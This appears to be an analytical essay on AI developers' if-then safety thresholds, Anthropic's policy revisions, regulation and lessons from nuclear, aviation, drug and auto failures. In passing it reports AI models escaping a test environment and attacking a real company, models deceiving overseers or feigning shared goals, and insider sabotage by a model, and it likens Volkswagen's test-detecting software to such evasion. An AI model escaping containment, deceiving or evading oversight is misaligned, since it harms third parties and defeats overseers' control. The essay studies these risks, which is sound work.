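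If a developer follows the rule when the probability is just over 5 percent, about 19 out of 20 responses will turn out to have been unnecessary. That may be worthwhile for the company's own safeguards, but it makes it harder to persuade anyone else. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made its public case weak.

Once people accept the rule, they can debate how harmful each kind of error would be instead of whether a test proves danger. The company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss. If a miss harms society 20 times as much as a false alarm, but the company expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, its own ratio is 2 to 1 and it will wait to act until the probability of danger reaches 33 percent. This is a strong reason to let regulators set the ratio. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate people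 to decide how much risk is acceptable.

If attackers could easily switch to another company's model, acting might prevent only half of the harm, so the ratio would fall from 20 to 10 and the trigger would rise to about 9 percent. This adjustment is logical for one company, but Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

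The other dispute is over who estimates P. With a trigger near 5 percent, the decision can depend on whether someone says 3 percent or 8, and few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart. METR doubts that employees are well calibrated even about how much AI helps their own work. Anthropic's survey couldn't have been used with this rule because its lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 percent. METR recommended adding an option for below 1 percent or letting people enter any figure, as well as using a larger sample and more neutral wording.

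Outside assessors would have less reason to give a low probability, but they need access to the company's evidence, and they may disagree with each other. Their disagreement can still inform the probability used in the rule. When METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July, it presumably meant a probability well above 5 percent, even though most of the researchers leaned the other way. At a ratio of 20 to 1, that would have been enough to act on. More testing can't settle whether the ratio should be that high for a response that could include years of delay, because that depends on how bad an unnecessary response would be compared with a failure to respond.

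## Whether a line drawn in advance holds when it becomes costly

A threshold written in advance is useful only if the developer still honors it when a model reaches it. Developers have had such thresholds for about three years. Anthropic has the fullest record, because it published the first policy and keeps a log of its revisions. Some revisions can be expected to correct real mistakes, since the people who wrote the first rules knew little about testing. But a company that wants to escape a rule can also claim that the rule was a mistake. To tell a correction from a retreat, it helps to ask whether the reason for the change would have been just as good if the company had been in no danger of breaking the rule, and whether anything else now serves the old rule's purpose.

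### Anthropic's first year under its own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Its tests had also lacked some elicitation techniques, and those in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic thought that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better.

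The three extra days did no obvious harm, and Anthropic says its teams used them to improve their elicitation. The buffer mattered more, because Anthropic had promised a margin that nobody knew how to measure. Anthropic admitted this publicly when few outsiders could have discovered it, but for a year before that, readers of the policy had reason to believe the margin existed.

In the most serious known lapse, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for conversations with contractors for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, so the lapse must have begun while the old policy, with its promise to stop, was still in force. Even under a strict policy, someone has to check that the safeguards are switched on.

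### Correction or retreat

Most of the later changes loosened the policy. The table lists the reasons given in the changelog to Anthropic's current policy, with a judgment on each.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Correction or retreat? |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024:** the testing interval grows from three months to six | Teams were testing often instead of thoroughly | Mostly a correction, though it also made compliance easier |
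| **October 2024:** informal estimates replace the sixfold buffer | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence | A correction, but one that left no minimum margin |
| **October 2024:** a model that can copy itself and keep running on its own leads to more testing, and no longer to ASL-3 protections automatically | At the level first described, the ability didn't call for those protections | Probably a correction, since Anthropic added a threshold for AI research at the same time |
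| **March 2025:** Anthropic no longer promises to write the tests for the next safety level ahead of time | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels | Mostly a retreat |
| **May 2025:** the ASL-3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk | Partly a correction, but badly timed |
| **February 2026:** Anthropic drops its general promise to delay | If one company paused, careless rivals would set the pace | A retreat, partly offset by Risk Reports |

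The longer interval had a reasonable defense in 2024. A forum post about that rewrite, *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, called six months fine for the time being. Its author expected to become uncomfortable with that interval once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, and would then want the final model tested before each release. The author also noted that requiring a test before launch gives a company a reason to rush. The concern about a six-month interval looks better founded now, because at the November 2026 pace METR's time horizons more than triple in that time.

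The same rewrite changed what Anthropic would do if it found it had underestimated a model already on sale. Under the 2023 policy, it would stop supplying the model to new customers. From 2024, it could use quicker interim protections instead, and would withdraw the model only if those were inadequate. Another discussion of the rewrite, *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy*, judged this slightly worse than the old rule. The new rule is certainly easier on the business, but a good interim filter could protect people better than halting new sales while existing customers kept the model.

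The two changes of 2025 came just before 22 May, when Anthropic first had to apply ASL-3. On 31 March, it gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models that needed the level below, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a much weaker duty, because a company can reconsider a list without writing any tests. The old promise would have forced Anthropic to say what ASL-4 was for while that level still seemed distant. The higher levels were still largely undefined when Anthropic abolished them eleven months later.

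On 14 May, eight days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change removed other sophisticated insiders from its scope too. For automated research, Anthropic said the main worry is a model that sabotages work inside the company, which has little to do with stolen weights. For biology, it said the worry is that large numbers of people will get hold of an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft.

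The argument about research is sound. The one about biology is weaker, because a single employee who copied the weights and published them would give everybody an unguarded model. The number of possible thieves affects only how likely this is. The timing also did damage, because Anthropic made the change a week before the standard applied, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had improved the standard or was unable to meet it. A year earlier, the change would have looked like an ordinary correction.

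OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a developer can keep to a threshold set in advance. The company had already defined the Critical level, and it accepted a real but bearable setback by pausing some training for two weeks when Astra might have reached that level. The Hugging Face incident also contributed to the decision.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

Anthropic's old policy allowed an exception if competitors were careless, and other companies have similar provisions. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Google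 DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because its thresholds applied to models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model that gave the same help as another developer's might therefore not meet them.

These clauses are reasonable in some ways. If a dangerous model is already available, delaying another one may prevent little harm, and a company that can never adjust to its rivals may refuse to promise anything. But if every developer has such a clause, each promise depends on the others. One careless release lets a second company weaken its safeguards, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, because the company has to announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor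 it is reacting to. A clause without conditions could let the least careful developer set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic's current policy also covers the opposite case. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. Anthropic wrote in the policy that no careful developer had yet paused while careless ones raced ahead. It changed its rules because it expected that situation to arise, so the old exception was never tested in practice.

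### Lines that people would have drawn in 2020

A more radical complaint is that developers keep moving the danger level as models approach it, even when nobody has written it down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, suggests that a cautious person in 2020 might have committed to a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close. The post therefore proposes that companies act as if they had made this commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place.

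The argument is useful because people who see models improve a little every month may accept behavior that would have shocked them five years earlier. Imagining a commitment made in 2020 is one way to recover that reaction. The example about containment is also much stronger now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked a real company, which is far worse than a toy example.

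But a line that someone imagines afterwards lacks the main advantage of a written one, because the person drawing it already knows what models have done and can choose a line they have crossed. People in 2020 also knew less about which abilities were dangerous. A line at "some degree" of agency, for example, would cover a model that books train tickets. Anthropic set a real threshold in 2023 for models that copy themselves, and later thought it was in the wrong place.

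The proposed response is also open-ended, because safety researchers may never agree on what protections are enough. A more modest version would probably be more persuasive. Whenever a developer decides that an old danger sign no longer matters, it could publish what the sign was, when models showed it, and what the developer has learned since.

### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 complicates the idea that a company will slow down only if it has committed to do so in advance. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei, Anthropic's CEO,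 wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

Anthropic's new policy did not require it to wait. The old version might have, because the company had already declared that it met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself decided to wait, and for how long.

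It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. This counts against the delay if the aim was to hold back AI progress, but Amodei's stated aim was mainly to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Six weeks of security work might matter even if the next model is almost as capable when it arrives.

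One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the pause for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The main weakness of relying on Anthropic's discretion is that the company hasn't published the higher standard it wants to meet, so when pretraining starts in January, outsiders won't be able to check whether it met the standard or got tired of waiting.

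So far, OpenAI has accepted a delay of a few weeks because of a written threshold, and Anthropic has done so by its own choice. Neither company has faced the harder case that Karnofsky described, in which adequate security might take years. These episodes are evidence that companies will accept a short delay for safety, but they are little evidence of how companies would respond to a long one.

Amodei also announced an experiment with a simpler rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making models more capable. The wait doesn't depend on whether a test finds danger, so there is less to argue about, although someone still has to decide which models count. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout a period of rapid automation, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two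 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. On these estimates, a two-week wait after every model would achieve more than a single six-week wait.

### Critics who no longer accept Anthropic's word

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort and gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

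The evidence for "weakened" is stronger than the evidence for "quietly". Anthropic dropped its promise to delay, but it published the new text and a long explanation, and it has usually released marked-up comparisons of later versions. The signatories agree that the company's reputation for safety is undeserved, but that doesn't mean they agree on what it should do. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting it to go faster. Others have founded companies that compete with Anthropic or work closely with its rivals.

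The statement still shows a drawback of relying on discretion. A company that relies on its own judgment needs people to trust that judgment, and each loosened promise gives them a reason not to. It is less clear that losing trust hurts the company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest share offering ever. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't care, since most had probably decided before the statement appeared. But Karnofsky expects embarrassment to partly replace binding triggers, and in this case a thousand critics had no visible effect on the share price.

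### A limit that competitors could share

Competition is the most common reason for weakening a promise, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits". Each would promise not to train beyond a certain point until people could better understand and monitor AI behavior. One possible milestone for that improvement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes and criticizes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

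The limit would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's log-perplexity is its average surprise per token:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it. A lower L means better predictions. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when L reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. This is an if-then commitment that doesn't name a danger, so it could slow developers down before an ability appears that nobody had thought to test for, which ordinary thresholds can't do.

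It is hard to agree on a common number because developers' models divide text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide it into many more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first has an L of 0.70 and the second 0.56. The second then seems to have gone far past the limit. Developers could fix this by measuring surprise per word or per letter. OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would be easy and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim objects that competitors shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

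The measure also leaves out much of modern training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but noted that the measure depends only on pretraining. Models learn to solve science problems and write code partly in a later stage of reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and keep making its models more capable.

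A commenter on Davidmanheim's post argues that under any limit on models, researchers would keep finding better methods while the companies wait, so capabilities could jump when the limit is lifted. The commenter would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and Lifland agrees. Computing power is easier to express as a number than danger, though somebody would have to decide which computing counts as research.

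### What the EU, California and New York require

Laws can limit a company's freedom to exempt itself from its commitments. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble it, applies from January 2027.

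| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must a developer name thresholds?** | Yes: measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached | Yes: its published framework must cover how it defines and assesses them, but the law sets no levels | Much the same as California |
| **When must it test?** | Before release, with lighter checks at trigger points that the developer sets | When its own framework requires; it must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model | Much the same as California |
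| **What must it report after an incident?** | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office, within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents, to the state, within 72 hours |
| **Who can punish a breach?** | The European Commission, under the AI Act: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

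The EU code comes closest to thresholds agreed in advance. A developer that signs it must leave a safety margin, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under tiers the developer chooses, and hold back or withdraw the model if it isn't. The developer could choose lenient tiers, but the Commission can challenge its reasoning.

California's approach in SB 53 is closer to regular risk reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is partly to gather evidence for later laws. The report says that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject, and that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

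SB 53 makes some promises binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. But the developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented most of the changes in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also keeps its obligations under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its better-known policy remains voluntary. The duty to explain each change in public probably matters more than a fine of $1 million, which is unlikely to deter a company that can raise $81 billion in a day.

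Older laws may prove more expensive. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

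No court has yet tested these allegations. If the state wins, companies will learn that a safety assurance can be enforceable even when no AI law requires it. This could make them keep their promises more carefully, but it could also make them promise less, which is a reason for laws to require certain commitments rather than leave them voluntary. A lawsuit comes after the fact, so it works best for harms that a company and a court can still put right.

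### Washington's case-by-case control

The federal government has relied more on its own discretion. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for officials to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

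The withdrawal showed that a government can stop a release within days, whereas no company's policy can stop a competitor's release. But a developer can't plan for a line it hasn't seen. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the testing framework works. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat two equally dangerous models alike, or whether political considerations affected a decision. Officials could set the standard after seeing a model's results, just as a company can when it hasn't committed to a threshold in advance.

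Amodei's proposed legislation would give such decisions a firmer legal basis. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release or even its training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors.

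Much of this resembles the if-then commitment that Anthropic gave up in February. The company's position is consistent, since it had argued that one developer couldn't carry the burden alone and that rules should bind all developers. Lifland supports the power to block models and expects contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would rather have a government make them than a company weighing the risks of its own product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further parts of the plan, which would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and under which a company that obeyed the new rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

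Members of Congress had made three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they settle beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would rely heavily on the regulator's judgment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, putting the burden on the developer whether or not anyone suspects a danger.

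The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, METR's time horizons would grow 32-fold if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

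## What other safety-critical industries learned

For decades, nuclear operators and the makers of aircraft, medicines and cars have worked under limits written in advance. Investigators, often with the legal power to demand documents, have studied these industries' worst failures closely, so the public knows far more about those failures than about most AI incidents. The table compares five cases using the same four questions.

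| Case | Who set the limit, and when? | How did they check it? | What did the check miss? | What revealed the miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Davis-Besse nuclear plant** | The regulator, in the operating license | Leak detectors and regular inspections | Acid eating through the reactor's lid | Inspections prompted by cracks at another plant |
| **Boeing 737 MAX** | The aviation regulator, which began using failure-rate targets in 1982 | Boeing's safety analysis and simulator tests | How pilots would react to a failed sensor and several alarms at once | Two crashes |
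| **Vioxx, a painkiller** | The researchers, before each trial | Controlled trials | Extra heart attacks and strokes | A longer trial, five years after approval |
| **Volkswagen diesels** | Regulators, years before the cars went on sale | A fixed laboratory test | Software that controlled pollution fully only during the test | University researchers, who measured the exhaust on the road |
| **Space Shuttle Challenger** | NASA and its contractor, during design | Inspection of the boosters after each flight | Very little: inspectors saw the damage and managers accepted it | The loss of the shuttle |

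All five cases are failures, so they can show how limits and tests go wrong, but not how often they work.

### A leak below the limit

A US nuclear reactor's operating license sets limits that engineers derive from an analysis of that plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, an operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. Automatic protection has to act before the reactor reaches the limit, leaving a safety buffer. The license also requires regular tests and specifies what the operator must do if equipment fails, an if-then commitment that the regulator can enforce. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a plant may run indefinitely with two working emergency generators and for seven days with one, but must shut down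 within 12 hours if it has none.

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the license allowed up to one gallon a minute of cooling water to leak from unidentified sources, but none through the metal boundary that holds the water in. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, leakage rarely exceeded 20 percent of the one-gallon limit. Meanwhile, water containing boric acid was escaping through a cracked tube in the reactor's lid. The acid ate through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining that was not designed to hold the pressure.

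Tests had shown that the acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year, even when a leak was too small for the detectors to measure. At that rate, it could get through the lid in about 20 months. A reading far below one gallon a minute was therefore almost no evidence that the lid was sound. The ban on boundary leaks was a better rule and would have required an immediate shutdown, but it had no effect while nobody knew about the leak.

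There were many signs of the leak. Between 1998 and 2002, the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks became unusable hundreds of times, and staff found rust and boric acid in the filters. The operator moved the monitors' sampling points and cleaned the air, but did not find the source. Because the leak kept disabling the monitors, and losing too many could force a shutdown within six hours, the operator asked the NRC to relax the shutdown rule. The NRC did so in November 1999.

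In 2001, another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, and the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel. The NRC considered ordering a shutdown but accepted mid-February as a compromise. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative office of Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. The agency underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. It had also inspected the plant less because it had rated the owner a "good performer".

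In March, a tube tipped sideways during repairs, and workers found the cavity when they examined the metal around it. The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC later reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant and was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had corrected its organizational problems.

The license specified what to do about a measured leak, but not about a strongly suspected one. When a leak was only suspected, the regulator bargained over dates, much as a company might do internally.

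### The wrong category for the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators set numerical targets for failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest one by starting from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once in a billion hours:

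10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so manufacturers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a dangerous event that requires only that failure has a probability of one in 100,000 in any given hour, while an event that requires two such independent sensors to fail in the same hour has a probability of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assigning such probabilities in 1982 because aircraft systems were becoming more complex. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* stresses that the numbers should supplement engineering judgment.

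The required reliability depends on how bad a failure would be. A "catastrophic" failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but a "major" one, which adds to the crew's workload without normally endangering the aircraft, may happen once in 100,000. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing rated unintended activation as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. That rating allowed the failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a "catastrophic" rating would have.

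Boeing used a simulator to check its assumption about how pilots would respond, moving the aircraft's tail as MCAS would. But the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, found that the tests did not include the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. In real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and produced warnings about speed and altitude. Pilots had to make sense of all this at once, which was much harder than the simulator test, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

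MCAS also changed during development from a fairly benign system to a much more aggressive one, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international team of regulators. Boeing reassessed the hazard in March 2016 and kept the same rating. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, the rules required Boeing to assess the changed parts and the areas they affected, but not every interaction across the whole aircraft. The reviewers concluded that complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. They also credited the certification process with a major part in aviation's safety record, then about one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

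On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew switched off the system that moved the tail and landed safely. Within nine days of the crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, an estimate made public at a congressional hearing a year later. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later.

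The FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the software's repeated commands among the safety issues it reviewed. A later rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardized how manufacturers must assess such systems, partly because of accidents in service. Testing after the fact did identify the problem, but regulators were still relying on pilots to cope with it when the second crash came, more than four months after the first.

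### Vioxx and the harm outside the main question

Before a trial begins, medical researchers state the main outcome they will measure, usually in a public register. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report the one that made the drug look best. Large trials often have an independent board that sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early, sometimes under numerical rules that the researchers set beforehand. Testing continues after approval, because even a large trial is small compared with the number of people who will take a successful drug.

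Merck developed the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 patients took it without a clear increase in heart attacks.

A trial of 8,076 people, published in 2000, then compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems, the trial's main outcome, with 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5 for naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because no group took a placebo.

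The researchers had also stopped counting heart problems earlier than stomach problems, so the published article left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors criticized this publicly in 2005. Setting a trial's rules in advance prevents some kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are fair.

A different trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, finally settled the matter. It followed 2,586 people for up to three years and did have a placebo group.

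| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The rate was 1.92 times as high with Vioxx, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The difference of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years is about one extra event for every 140 people who take the drug for a year. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. By then, tens of millions of people had taken it. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues used the records of a large Californian health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

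Ordinary use had produced far more evidence than the trial, but it was hard to interpret. Doctors often see heart attacks and could not tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Their reports are better at revealing an unusual injury than an increase in a common one, because detecting an increase requires a comparison group. An AI developer that waited for reports of misuse would face the same difficulty if its model made phishing, say, 50 percent more frequent.

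The FDA also had limited power to act on what it learned, and did not agree with Merck on a stronger warning about heart risks until April 2002. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require new studies and safety warnings after approval. The FDA has since built a system for searching the health records of many millions of patients. It can now look for harms itself rather than only wait for complaints, but someone still has to ask whether a particular drug causes a particular harm.

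### Cars that recognized the test

US regulators limited the nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 0.07 grams per mile. They checked this in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold cars whose software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software applied the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

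Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference with a small grant from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so it was unlikely that the equipment was faulty or the limit impossible to meet.

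The researchers who found the high emissions were not looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but emissions were still high when California's regulator retested them. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software.

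Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing laboratory tests even if the tests had been more frequent. Exposing the company's software required a test under different conditions, run by people whose income did not depend on the result. The legal limit was also essential, because without it Volkswagen could have argued about how clean a diesel car ought to be. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

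### Damage that became normal

The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals between their segments. Hot gas was not supposed to reach or damage the seals, but from 1981 onward, engineers inspecting the boosters after flights sometimes found that it had. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance".

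On one space shuttle flight before the Challenger disaster, gas burned through a third of a seal's radius. Since tests suggested that a seal would work until it had lost its whole radius, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, rejected the reasoning because the seals were not supposed to erode at all. He called such signs "warnings that something is wrong." *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes him to argue that AI developers must understand their systems. The same objection applies to a safety buffer. If a model has already done something its developer thought it couldn't do, its distance from the next threshold is reassuring only if the developer knows why the first prediction failed.

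In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it. He did so for six flights in a row.

The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the boosters' seals. They recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA officials objected to adding a launch rule so late, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The air was 36 degrees at launch. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

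The commission found that the seals had shown damage on all four earlier flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300:

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) = 0.0033

During the discussion, people had concentrated on the flights with damage. These included both cold and warm flights, so the pattern was hard to see without the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

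### Who can say stop

Of the five cases, Challenger is the best argument for a limit agreed in advance. NASA already had the crucial data, and a rule against launching in colder weather than on any previous flight would have prevented the disaster if the launch managers had been unable to waive it. Volkswagen is the best argument for independent testing. On the 737 MAX, a stricter target for catastrophic failures would not have helped, because Boeing had misclassified the failure. Airline pilots might well have found the mistake before anyone died if they had flown a simulated flight with a failed sensor, an exercise similar to red-teaming.

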